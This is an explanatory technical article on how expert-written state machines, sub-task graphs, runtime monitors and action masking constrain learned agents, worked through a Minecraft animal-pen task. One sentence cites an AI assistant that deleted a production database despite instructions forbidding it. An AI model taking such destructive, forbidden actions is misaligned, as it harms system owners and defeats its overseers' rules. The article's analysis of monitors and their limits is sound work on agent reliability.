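# Expert-Written State Machines of Sub-Tasks as Constraints on Learned Agents

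## Background: learned agents, long tasks and written procedures

An expert-written state machine of sub-tasks is a work procedure that a computer can run. A person who knows the job writes down its parts, their order, and a test for when each part is finished. A learned agent, which is a program that got its behaviour from data rather than hand-written rules, then does the job within that procedure. Engineers have built such systems for video games, robots and software agents based on language models, usually because people can often state the order of a job easily but cannot write down the skills it needs, such as walking over rough ground or recognising a cow. Training on examples can supply those skills, but it is less reliable for making an agent follow a long plan.

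*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) describes an example from a 2022 competition in the video game Minecraft. An agent had to build a pen beside a village house and get at least two animals of the same kind into it without harming the village. It started with fences, gates and food that attracts animals. It had five minutes, or 6,000 steps at 20 steps a second, and ended the attempt itself by pressing the Escape key.

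### Policies, demonstrations and cloning

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action from what it observes. In a learned agent, the policy is usually a neural network. The Minecraft agent's policy takes the screen image as input and outputs a probability for each possible key press and mouse movement. An unconstrained policy chooses every action this way, with no expert-written procedure constraining it.

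A demonstration is a recording of someone competent doing the job. The Minecraft recordings pair each frame of the game with the human player's keyboard and mouse inputs. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the behaviour in such recordings. It suits jobs that are easy to show but hard to score, such as building a good pen. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that it generally aims to match the expert rather than do better.

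Behaviour cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. It treats each recorded pair of an observation *o* and the demonstrator's action *a* as a separate example for learning to predict the action from the observation. Training adjusts the policy π to maximise the sum of log π(*a* | *o*) over all recorded pairs, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible.

If every player in the recorded demonstrations builds the pen before looking for animals, the recordings do not show whether that order is necessary or only habitual. An expert who writes a procedure can state which it is in one line.

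Agents built on language models are also learned agents, because a language model is a learned policy whose observation is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its training begins with imitating existing text, which Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat as a special case of behaviour cloning.

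### Why long tasks are hard for a cloned policy

Training covers only situations that the demonstrators got into. Once the policy runs by itself, its own actions determine what it observes next. Suppose the Minecraft agent turns a little too far and ends up facing the inside corner of a half-built fence. If no demonstrator stood there, the policy has no good example to follow. Its next action is more likely to be wrong and may lead to a situation even less like the demonstrations, a problem researchers call compounding error.

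Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as follows. Let *T* be the number of steps. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy departs from the expert's action, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Let *J* be the total expected cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

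*J*(cloned policy) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε

The policy can make its first mistake at any of *T* steps, with a probability of about ε at each. In the worst case, that mistake spoils all the remaining steps, of which there are at most *T*.

Over the 6,000 steps of the pen task, a policy that errs once in 10,000 steps would make 0.6 errors on average if errors stayed separate, while the bound allows 3,600. Ross and colleagues also quote an exact formula for one bad case, which corresponds to a chain of two-valued outputs where an error makes every later output wrong until another error happens to correct it. With the same figures, that formula gives about 1,250 wrong steps.

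Mistakes in Minecraft are less serious than this, since a player who has turned too far can usually turn back. Ross and colleagues measure how serious a mistake is with a number *u*, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy's error rate is ε in the situations it gets itself into, the extra cost is at most *uT*ε, which grows only in proportion to *T* as long as *u* stays small. Turning too far has a small *u*, while pressing Escape before the animals are in the pen has a large one because it ends the attempt, leaving the expert no chance to repair it.

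The same authors proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to reach a low error rate in those situations. The trainer runs the current policy, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method against compounding error. Its drawback is that the expert must stay available throughout training.

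### What theory since 2024 has changed

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that behaviour cloning can avoid the *T*² that theorists had long thought inherent to it. The inequality above still holds, but they studied how many demonstrations a policy needs to come within a given distance of the expert. Their analysis assumes the log-probability objective described above, a network that can represent the expert's policy, and the same network at every step. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall then grows in proportion to *T* when every step carries its own reward, but does not grow with *T* when the total reward at stake is fixed, as in a job that simply succeeds or fails. In tests on a simulated walking body and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert did not widen as the runs got longer.

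These conditions are demanding. Rohatgi and colleagues later studied networks that cannot represent the expert, which is a common problem. For example, the expert may remember what happened a minute ago while the network receives only the current frame. Errors then grow with task length again, and no training objective that simply adds up a loss for each step can avoid an error factor proportional to *T* in the worst case. The pen task has this problem because an agent with its back to the pen cannot tell from the current frame whether it has already built one.

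Clean demonstrations matter just as much. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied an expert who acts at random some fraction of the time. Once that fraction exceeds roughly 1/*T*, the number of recordings that cloning needs to match the error-free expert grows exponentially with *T* in the worst case. Asking the same expert about the learner's own runs reduces this growth to polynomial. For the pen task, the threshold is about one random action in 6,000, and few people at a keyboard would make so few errors.

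Imitation learning is harder for robots than for game-playing agents or language models, because robot actions such as joint angles and motor forces vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic cloned policy can make errors in use that exceed its training error by a factor exponential in the task length *T*, even in physical systems that damp out disturbances by themselves. More elaborate policies can avoid this error growth, and so can plain cloning if the demonstrations are varied enough. In systems that do not damp disturbances, every method that learns from recorded demonstrations alone fails in the worst case.

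Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly every large robot policy of recent years predicts and executes several actions at a time. Based on their experiments, they attribute part of the benefit to reduced compounding error, although on a set of 90 simulated tasks a policy that chose single actions from slightly old observations did as well. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) tries a different remedy, allowing a cloned policy to halt partway through a run when the environment no longer behaves as it did in training.

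The quadratic bound is therefore a sound warning about a mechanism, but neither it nor a low error on the recordings is a good predictor of how a particular agent will perform. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, success in use depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations that the robot meets.

### Sub-tasks and state machines

All of these results concern the total cost or reward of a run. A written procedure also describes the parts of the job and how they relate, which these results leave out.

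A sub-task is a named part of a job with a recognisable start and finish. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of leaving a building by going to the elevator, taking it down and walking out. In the paper's formal version, each sub-task has its own policy, which picks the actions, and a completion test, which returns true or false for the current situation. A higher-level rule selects a sub-task, and the agent works on it until the test returns true or it reaches a step limit. The rule then selects again.

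Le and colleagues train the higher-level rule from expert feedback. An expert can also write it by hand, and the result is then a state machine: a finite set of machine states, each standing for a sub-task in progress, with rules for moving between them. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, wrote one for an earlier edition of the pen task. It has six steps:

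1. Search for open ground.
2. Build the pen.
3. Go to the nearest animals.
4. Hold out food to attract them.
5. Lead them back to the pen.
6. Move away and signal the end.

A cloned policy did the searching, and the engineers scripted most of the rest.

Dividing the job into sub-tasks shortens the stretches over which errors can compound. At one error in 10,000 steps, the classical bound allows 3,600 bad steps in a single run of 6,000, but only 600 in six runs of 1,000 (100 in each). This reduction depends on each sub-task starting in the sort of situation from which demonstrators began it, and a botched sub-task can easily leave the next one starting in a different situation.

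The machine state, which is the sub-task that the program has recorded as current, may not match the real situation, which is where the agent, the fence and the animals are. Competition rules barred the agent from reading its true position, so Goecks and colleagues estimated it from the agent's own key presses, counting 0.216 metres for every frame of walking. They could not reliably detect when an obstacle had stopped the agent, so ten seconds of walking on the spot against a wall would put the estimate 43 metres out. A machine that relied on this estimate could record the animals as back at the pen while the agent stood somewhere else in the village. It would then start later sub-tasks before the agent was in position to do them.

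### Constraint and guidance

An expert's knowledge can constrain a learned agent by ruling actions out, or guide it by making some actions more likely while leaving the others possible. As an example of a constraint, while the machine state is "lead the animals back", the program could discard any press of the Escape key, however high a probability the network gave it. Written instructions, additional training examples and small adjustments to the network's probabilities are all forms of guidance.

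Two entries to the 2022 Minecraft competition illustrate the difference. Milani and colleagues report that the team GoUp used a finite state machine to control which component ran, so the learned walking policy could not choose actions while a building script was running. The team voggite lowered the probability of walking forward once the agent had started to build, so its agent could still wander off while building, but less often.

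Guidance may be too weak when a single violation can do serious harm. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite an AI assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, accept that training can encourage an agent to follow an operating procedure, but they want the procedure turned into permissions and independent gates that the agent cannot waive. The counterargument is that a constraint enforces the expert's mistakes along with the expert's knowledge. If the written procedure allows an animal pen to be built only on level ground and the village stands on a slope, a constrained agent cannot build one, whereas a guided agent might find a way.

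### Four meanings of reliability

Calling an agent reliable may mean that it finishes the task. In the example, the task is finished when two animals of one kind are in a pen with a gate. Most benchmark scores measure reliability in this sense.

An agent can complete a task without following the required procedure. The competition rules count taking animals from an existing pen as harm to the village, so an agent that quickly filled its own pen this way would break them. Pan and colleagues say a definition of failure must cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues measure compliance as the share of tasks without a violation. They leave their safety score, which combines compliance with the severity of violations, out of their overall average because, they argue, averaging would hide rare but disastrous breaches.

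Predictability here means how well a person can say in advance what the agent will do next. Rabanser and colleagues use the word for whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Their measure of trajectory consistency is closer to the sense used here. It compares the actions and their order across repeated runs of one task. They also score the consistency of outcomes, as (2*p* − 1)² for a task on which the agent succeeds with frequency *p*. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always fails scores 1, so a high score does not mean that the agent is useful.

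Transparency is how well a person can tell, by inspecting a system, what it is doing and why. The expert systems of earlier decades were transparent because their reasoning consisted of explicit rules that anyone could read. A language model can write an account of its reasoning, but Pan and colleagues warn that the account may not reflect the process that produced the answer. A state machine around a learned policy falls between the two. An observer can see the current sub-task and the rule that led to it, but not why the network pressed a particular key.

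## Ordering, alternatives and mandatory completion in a sub-task graph

The state machine that Goecks and colleagues wrote for the animal pen task runs its steps in one fixed order. Part of that order is necessary, since an agent cannot lead animals into a pen that does not exist yet. The rest was the engineers' choice, because the agent could just as well look for animals before building the pen. A sub-task graph records only which sub-tasks depend on which others, allows any order that respects those dependencies, and marks the sub-tasks that must be completed before the job can end.

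### The graph and the pen example

The graph consists of a finite set *V* of sub-tasks (its nodes), a precondition for each sub-task, and a set *R* of required sub-tasks. A precondition is a logical formula, built with AND and OR, about which other sub-tasks are finished. While the agent works, a program keeps a completion vector *x* with one entry per sub-task. The entry *x*(*v*) is 1 once the completion test for *v* has returned true, and 0 until then. A sub-task *v* is eligible if its precondition holds for the current *x* and *x*(*v*) = 0. The agent may work only on eligible sub-tasks, and it may end the job only when *x*(*v*) = 1 for every *v* in *R*.

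*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Zero-shot Generalization with Subtask Dependencies* (Sohn, Oh and Lee, 2018) uses this form for preconditions, eligibility and completion in its subtask graph. In one example, an agent must get firewood or coal before it can light a furnace. Each sub-task carries a reward, but the graph doesn't require the agent to complete any of them.

For the pen, it helps to treat luring the animals as one sub-task and closing the gate as another:

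| Sub-task | Precondition |
|---|---|
| Find a site | none |
| Build the pen | site found |
| Find animals | none |
| Lure the animals in | pen built AND animals found |
| Close the gate | animals lured in |
| End the episode | gate closed |

The required set *R* contains the first five. Without any rules, six sub-tasks can follow one another in 6! = 720 orders. Luring depends on everything above it in the table, closing depends on luring, and ending depends on closing, so these three take the last three places. The other three sub-tasks have 3! = 6 arrangements, half of which put building before the site. That leaves three orders:

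1. site, pen, animals, lure, close, end
2. site, animals, pen, lure, close, end
3. animals, site, pen, lure, close, end

The state machine of Goecks and colleagues allows only the order that starts with the site and the pen. The expert-written graph rules out the same 717 incorrect orders but allows all three that work.

### Ordering constraints

The constraint "build the pen before luring" forbids the agent to start luring while the pen is unfinished. It permits everything else, including never luring at all. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, write such rules for language-model agents in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. With their operator W ("weak until"), the pen rule is

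¬lure W built

The agent may not start luring until the pen is finished, so if the pen is never finished, luring is never allowed. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a rule language that expresses such ordering constraints with the predicates Before and After.

An ordering rule often has to identify the objects involved as well. In Anand and colleagues' travel-booking example, an agent must check the distance of a route before booking it, and checking Toronto–Chicago does not permit it to book Toronto–Montreal. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) formalises an airline's rule that every cancellation must follow a check of the same reservation confirming that the passenger had flown none of its flights. Similarly, a rule for an agent building two pens would need to specify which pen must be finished. Otherwise, the agent could lead the cows to a half-built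 pen once it had finished the pig pen.

When ordering is all that matters, the expert can draw a precedence graph, which has only nodes and arrows. *TaPeR* (Röfer, Stepanova and Valada, 2026), which extracts such graphs from demonstrations, defines a path from one step to another to mean that the first must always come before the second. Steps with no path between them are independent. For example, someone assembling an electronic device may fit either the battery or the circuit board first, but must not close the case until it contains both. The graph for the pen example needs five arrows. An arrow from the site to luring would be redundant because the path through the pen already implies that order.

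A precondition of this kind refers to a past event, so it can mislead when the result does not last. For example, the agent may find two cows, mark "find animals" as finished, and spend a minute building while the cows wander off, but the completion vector still allows luring. The expert has to decide whether the rule should concern what the agent has done or what is true now, and some notations make one much easier to write than the other.

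### Alternatives

The pen machine contains one alternative. Once the pen is up, the agent walks to the closest animals marked on its map, or explores if it has not seen any. In the graph, two sub-tasks, "return to remembered animals" and "explore for new ones", replace "find animals". The precondition for luring becomes

pen built AND (returned OR explored)

Neither search belongs to *R*, since either will do.

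An agent that uses exactly one of the searches has 2 × 3 = 6 permitted orders. The OR also allows it to use both. The site, the pen, luring and closing still keep their order, with ending last, and the two searches can go anywhere before the end as long as at least one precedes luring. That adds 24 orders, 12 with both searches before luring and 12 with one of them after it. Some of the 30 orders are pointless, such as those where the agent explores for new animals after shutting the gate.

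The expert can get back to six by adding a NOT precondition to each search, so that finishing one makes the other ineligible. Sohn and colleagues allow NOT in preconditions for cases such as a cook with one egg left, who can make an omelette or an egg sandwich but not both.

NOT conditions can create dead ends. Without them, finishing a sub-task can make others eligible but can never make an unfinished one ineligible, so no permitted choice blocks the rest of the job as long as every sub-task can succeed. Suppose the completion test counts "return to remembered animals" as passed when the agent reaches the marked spot, but the cows have left. The agent has nothing to lure, and the NOT condition now rules out exploring. A stricter completion test that also requires a cow to be present would prevent this.

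An OR does not specify who chooses between the alternatives. In the pen machine, the expert chooses by writing a guard, a condition that decides which branch the machine may take. Guards may fail to cover every case. If the agent may return only to animals within 30 metres, and may explore only if its map shows no animals, then an agent whose nearest known cow is 40 metres away has no permitted move. He and colleagues represent a language-model agent's plan as a graph of steps with guards, and use an automated verifier to confirm, before the agent acts, that at least one guard will hold at every step.

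### Two rules about finishing

Requiring an agent to finish a sub-task can mean two things. A no-abandonment rule forbids the agent from leaving a sub-task before finishing it. A finish-before-ending rule forbids the agent from ending the job until the sub-task is done.

A sub-task may have to be completed before the episode ends, or it may have to be finished without interruption once started, and either requirement can apply without the other. The agent has to build the pen before the episode ends, but it can safely stop to look at a passing cow and then resume. It might never need to walk through a villager's garden, but if it opens the garden gate, it should close it before doing anything else.

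Preconditions cannot express a no-abandonment rule, because the completion vector records only finished work. The expert has to mark the sub-task separately, which in a state machine means giving its state a single exit that opens when the completion test returns true. Few sub-tasks should have such a strict rule. Goecks and colleagues added a sub-task for getting out of water, which takes over whenever an image classifier detects that the agent is swimming. If the agent had to finish a fence first, it could drown. A cow standing in the gateway could also make the gate impossible to close, so a practical rule needs a list of exceptions and a time limit.

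The set *R* contains the rules about what the agent must finish before ending. Anand and colleagues show that ordering constraints cannot replace these rules, because an agent that checks the distance and then stops without booking anything breaks no ordering rule. They therefore add obligations with the operator F ("eventually"), and treat the requested booking as an obligation that stays open until the booking system confirms it.

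Rewards are a weaker way to make a sub-task mandatory. In the problem Sohn and colleagues set, the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can in the time available. Such an agent will leave the gate open if it can earn more by spending the last few seconds on something else. To make closing the gate mandatory in practice, the expert would have to set the reward for closing it above anything the agent could gain by skipping it.

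The rule also enforces only the steps the expert remembered to list. Goecks and colleagues say the job includes locking the animals in, but their published list of steps for the pen goes straight from standing inside it with the animals to moving away. If a program checked that list before allowing the episode to end, the episode could still end with the gate open.

### What refusing actions can secure

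A monitor is a program that checks each action before it takes effect, and some monitors can only allow or refuse the action. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that halt a program when it is about to break a rule, and proves that they can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens by some definite moment, after which nothing can repair it. Monitors are limited to such rules because they can use only the run so far. They cannot let a run break a rule temporarily and rely on later steps to repair it, since the run might stop before those steps happen.

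Starting to lure without a pen is a violation of this sort, so a monitor can prevent it by refusing the first luring action. It can also require that one of the two searches has succeeded before luring starts. But a monitor can never establish a violation of "the agent closes the gate at some point", because however long the gate has stood open, the agent could still close it in the next step. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a liveness property.

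A no-abandonment rule forbids switching to another task and also requires finishing the current one. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except serving that customer, but it cannot guarantee the service, because the seller can stop acting altogether. Similarly, when the agent is supposed to be closing the gate, a monitor can block every key press that belongs to another sub-task, but the agent can still stand in front of the open gate until its time runs out.

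The finish-before-ending rule works better because it is in effect an ordering constraint on the action that ends the job. In the 2022 version of the pen task, that action is pressing Escape, and a monitor can block it until all five required sub-tasks are finished. Anand and colleagues' system does this for language-model agents, blocking the call that ends the interaction while a duty is unfulfilled. Blocking the action prevents the agent from ending early, but it does not complete the unfinished sub-tasks, such as closing the gate.

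The five-minute limit will also end the episode whatever the monitor does. Schneider points out that a monitor can stop a program but cannot stop time, so it cannot enforce deadlines measured in seconds, even though such deadlines are safety properties. If the deadline counts the program's own steps instead, the monitor can prevent a violation by stopping the program.

According to Schneider, telling the agent that its action was refused and letting it try another does not make any more rules enforceable. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can suppress actions and insert its own. Their "edit automaton" can enforce, for example, the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. It holds back the program's actions while making them appear to the program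 to have run, and releases them all once the audit arrives. If the audit never comes, none of the actions take effect, so the program has not broken the rule.

Holding actions back works only if there are moments when every obligation has been met, so that the monitor can release the actions it has stored. Ligatti and colleagues show that the rule "whatever you open, you must eventually close" is enforceable for one resource but not for two. A program with two resources might always close each one eventually after opening it, yet never have both closed at the same time.

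The more serious problem for agents is that many actions cannot wait. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and needs the reply before it can continue. Similarly, an agent placing a fence post in Minecraft chooses its next key press from a picture that should already show the post. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a corresponding limit for programs that check an agent's actions before they take irreversible effect. No such program can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If it lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come, but blocking the payment would also stop agents that would have confirmed.

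Inserting actions is a more promising way to get the pen closed. The state machine could hand control to a script that closes the gate, much as Goecks and colleagues used a script to build the pen. This is only as reliable as the script, which will fail if it starts with the agent two blocks to the left of the gate.

A monitor can also refuse actions that break no rule yet but make completion impossible. For example, if luring requires food, the monitor can stop the agent from throwing away the last of it. Anand and colleagues do this by treating the job as a game between the agent and its environment. Before the agent starts, their program works out which calls would make a later violation unavoidable and which would help fulfil an outstanding duty. It blocks the former and recommends the latter. A separate system by He and colleagues checks the agent's whole plan in advance, including any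 actions that the rules require later, although the agent may still depart from the plan once it starts.

These additions respond to a practical problem with plain refusal. Anand and colleagues found that an agent which gets no advice may repeatedly attempt blocked calls. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent completes the task safely. In the experiments reported in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026), the errors that remained with an enforcing gate included required steps that the agent had omitted.

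### The pen in different notations

An expert can write the same procedure in several notations, which differ mainly in how much work it takes to express each structure. *SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a flat state machine as having states, events that trigger transitions between them, guards on those transitions, an initial state and a set of final states. Alternatives are easy to write as two transitions with different guards. A rule that a sub-task must be finished before the procedure ends holds if every route to a final state passes through that sub-task.

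Free ordering is much harder to encode. If each machine state stands for a sub-task in progress and the machine has no other memory, the three permitted orders of the pen task need ten machine states instead of six. "Find animals" appears three times because what comes next depends on whether the agent has already found a site and built the pen. For ten sub-tasks that the agent may do in any order, the same construction needs 5,120 machine states, while a precedence graph needs ten nodes and no arrows. Engineers avoid this growth by fixing one order, as Goecks and colleagues did, or by storing the completion vector separately and testing it in the guards.

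A hierarchical state machine groups machine states under a parent, and a transition written for the parent applies to all its children. The rule about escaping from water, for example, needs only one transition from the parent, whereas a flat machine needs one from every sub-task. The machine must still store which sub-task it interrupted if the agent is to resume it.

Behaviour trees handle interruptions differently. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees in Robotics* (Styrud, Iovino and colleagues, 2026) describes a signal, called a tick, that travels from the root of the tree to its leaves at a regular rate. Each leaf is an action or a condition and returns Success or Failure, or Running if it is an action that needs more time. A Sequence node ticks its children from left to right and succeeds once all of them have succeeded. A Fallback node also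 ticks its children from left to right but succeeds as soon as one of them does.

For the pen, a Sequence would put building before luring. The two searches would sit under a Fallback, so the agent would explore only if returning to the remembered animals failed. This adds a preference that the OR in the graph does not contain. A water check near the root would interrupt whatever the agent was doing if the agent entered water. Once the agent was dry, the next tick would reach the first unfinished part of the job without any record of where the agent had left off.

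State machines and behaviour trees thus have opposite defaults. A state machine stays in a sub-task unless the expert writes an exit. This suits a rule against abandoning sub-tasks, but the expert can easily forget to write an exit for an emergency. A behaviour tree continually rechecks its conditions and drops a running action when a higher-priority condition changes. This suits emergencies, but the expert has to add some form of memory to make the agent persist.

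*Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that has to bring a cube to a delivery point, but whose behavior tree checks "robot at the delivery point" before "cube in hand". The robot drives to the delivery point, then sets off to fetch the cube. As soon as it moves, the position check fails and the robot turns back, repeating the cycle endlessly. A pen-building tree that kept checking "animals in view" could fail in the same way, because animals following the agent are usually behind it.

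The same study tested both notations on a robot that fetched and delivered objects, using identical low-level skills, first in simulation and then on a real machine. The notation did not affect the robot's behaviour, but trees became easier to maintain than state machines as the task grew. A state machine can react to disturbances if every failure leads to a selector state, which inspects the situation and restarts the right sub-task. By Iovino and colleagues' measure, the effort of adding this to a state machine with *M* actions is 3(*M* + 1), or 21 for six actions, plus *M* − 1 for each state that connects directly to all the others, compared with zero for a behaviour tree.

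*Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) attributes the difference between state machines and behaviour trees to how their modules connect. *N* modules in a state machine can have *N*² transitions, while a module in a tree only has to report whether it succeeded. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) notes that state machines run only when an event occurs, which avoids the computation needed for constant ticking. A hierarchical state machine can reproduce a behaviour tree exactly, so the choice is about convenience. A job with a few firm stages and strict rules against leaving them is easier to write as a state machine, while one with frequent interruptions is easier to write as a tree.

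Unlike either notation, a precedence graph is a natural way to leave the order open, but it cannot express the pen's alternative. Neither search must always come before luring, so the graph cannot have an arrow from either search to luring, and without one it would allow luring before any animals are found. The AND/OR graph of Sohn and colleagues covers both free ordering and alternatives, but not repetition, because a sub-task stops being eligible once the agent has done it. If a cow walks back out through the gate, the agent cannot lure it in again under this graph, whereas a state machine needs only one transition back.

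A graph that leaves several sub-tasks eligible also needs something to choose among them. Sohn and colleagues' first method for this starts from a score that gives half of each sub-task's reward when its precondition is met and the other half when the agent completes it. With **r** for the list of rewards, **x** for the completion vector and **e** for a vector that has a 1 for each sub-task whose precondition holds, whether or not the agent has finished it, the score is

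*U* = **r** · (**x** + **e**) / 2

The method replaces AND and OR with smooth approximations, so that a program can calculate how much finishing each sub-task would raise the score and favour those that would raise it most. A neural network learned to imitate these choices, then improved by trial and error. In two simulated two-dimensional worlds, the network chose near-optimal orders, even for graphs larger than any it had trained on. In one run, it prioritised a sub-task with a negative reward, along with that sub-task's preconditions, because many other sub-tasks depended on it.

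## How the machine steers the learned agent at each step

After a graph or state machine selects the next sub-task, a program repeats a short cycle to turn that choice into key presses or motor commands. Practical systems differ mainly in how the current sub-task affects the policy's choice of action and how the program detects that the sub-task is finished.

### The control cycle

In pseudocode, with *m* for the machine state and *x* for the completion vector, the cycle is:

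```
m ← first sub-task;  x ← all zeros
repeat
    o ← observe()
    if finished(m, o):
        x[m] ← 1
        m ← next(m, x, o)
    else if steps spent in m > limit(m):
        m ← recovery(m, o)
    if m has a script:
        a ← script(m, o)
    else:
        p ← policy(o, m)
        a ← sample from p, restricted to allowed(m, x)
    act(a)
until the episode ends
```

Suppose the Minecraft agent is luring cows into its pen. The program runs the completion test for luring on the latest frame. The test returns false and the step limit has not been reached, so the machine state stays the same. The policy then assigns a probability to every key press, the program removes Escape because the gate is still open, and the agent presses one of the remaining keys. The cycle starts again a twentieth of a second later. Le and colleagues use a similar loop, with a learned rule in place of the expert-written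 function `next`.

The test comes before the action because an extra action can undo finished work. In Minecraft, the same click opens and closes a gate, so an agent that clicks again after closing the gate will reopen it.

This is harder to avoid with policies that output several actions at a time, since actions computed for the old sub-task may still be queued when it ends. The robot controller in *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) predicts 50 actions and executes at most the first 30. Before any of them run, a separate evaluator judges progress, and if it finds the sub-task finished, the program discards the batch and moves on. But the evaluator runs only once per batch, so if a sub-task finishes on the third action, the robot can still execute another 27 actions for it.

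### Connecting the machine to the policy

The most direct way to connect the machine to the agent is to train a separate policy for each sub-task and let the machine's state determine which one runs. Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Directed-Info GAIL*, point out that each policy then has to handle a smaller range of situations, which makes it easier to learn. But each policy learns only from its own sub-task's part of the recordings. For example, walking with a cow in view is useful both when approaching animals and when leading them home, and the policies for these two sub-tasks would each have to learn it.

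Alternatively, a single policy can receive the current sub-task as an extra input. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm by adding the word "now" and the active step to the written instruction. Its program splits instructions into steps built from seven operations, such as pick, place and close. Many tasks involve picking up a bowl, so recordings of all of them train the same skill, which helps when there are only five demonstrations per task. In half of the training examples, the policy receives only the original instruction, so that it can still follow instructions without the extra text.

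A policy may need this input because the picture alone does not determine the right action. An agent standing at the open gate of its pen should keep leading the cows in during one sub-task and close the gate during the next. *PALM* (2026) gives its robot policy an estimate of progress within the current stage for the same reason. *GraphPoint* (Luo and Wang, 2026) tested how much such information matters on pairs of tasks that started from matching scenes, such as putting a bowl on a plate or to the right of it. On combinations of object and position absent from training, the policy succeeded 80.0% of the time when it received the type of action and the position, and 8.3% of the time when it received neither.

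Both methods guide the agent's individual actions without forbidding any, although the machine fully controls which sub-task is current. For example, a policy trained only on luring will seldom press Escape, because demonstrators seldom did so while luring, but it still can.

Masking does forbid actions. Let *A* be the set of actions that the machine permits at this moment, and let α be the total probability that the policy assigns to them:

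α = sum of π(*a* | *o*) over all *a* in *A*

The masked policy is then

*q*(*a* | *o*) = π(*a* | *o*) / α if *a* is in *A*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a policy assigns 0.5 to placing a block, 0.3 to moving and 0.2 to ending the episode, and the machine forbids ending. The allowed actions then have a total probability of α = 0.8, and dividing by α raises placing to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and moving to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375.

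*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual way to keep an agent from choosing forbidden actions. A network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Before this step, the program replaces the score of every forbidden action with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000. If four actions have equal scores, each has a probability of 0.25, and masking one raises the others to a third each. Game programmers mostly mask moves that the rules make impossible, but *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) uses the same method to impose people's knowledge of a job.

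A program can also shift the probabilities without setting any of them to zero, as the team voggite did when it made walking less likely during building. In the example above, subtracting 3 from the score for ending lowers its probability from 0.2 to about 0.012. Still, if the policy kept producing the same probabilities for the next 100 steps, or five seconds of play, the agent would have a 71% chance of ending the episode in that time.

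Motor commands vary continuously, so a program cannot list and remove the forbidden ones. Instead, it can pass each proposed command through a safety filter, which replaces any that would lead to a violation. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), built for robots that compete against each other, leaves a command alone if a learned critic rates it safe. Otherwise it searches for the nearest command the critic accepts, and a fallback policy takes over if it finds none. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) notes that a conservative filter overrides a competent policy early and often, while a permissive one lets a poor policy get so close to danger that the eventual correction is abrupt and disruptive. It proposes setting the filter's strictness by estimating how far the policy can be trusted on the current input.

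The machine can also bypass the policy and run a script. Goecks and colleagues used a script for building the pen, which requires an exact sequence of clicks that demonstrators perform in slightly different ways. Scripts also work well between sub-tasks. At every change of sub-task, Luo and Wang have the robot open and lift its gripper, and they clear the policy's record of recent frames, so that the next sub-task starts from a more standard position.

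### When the permitted actions are improbable

Masking can make a policy's behaviour erratic if it removes 98% of the probability, though removing 20% hardly changes it. Suppose the policy assigns 0.98 to ending, 0.015 to placing a block and 0.005 to moving. If ending is forbidden, the remaining probability α is 0.02, so the program multiplies the other two by 50 to get 0.75 and 0.25. If the network had given moving 0.015 instead, a difference of one percentage point, the result would have been 0.5 each. Training does little to make such small probabilities accurate, yet after masking they determine which action the agent takes.

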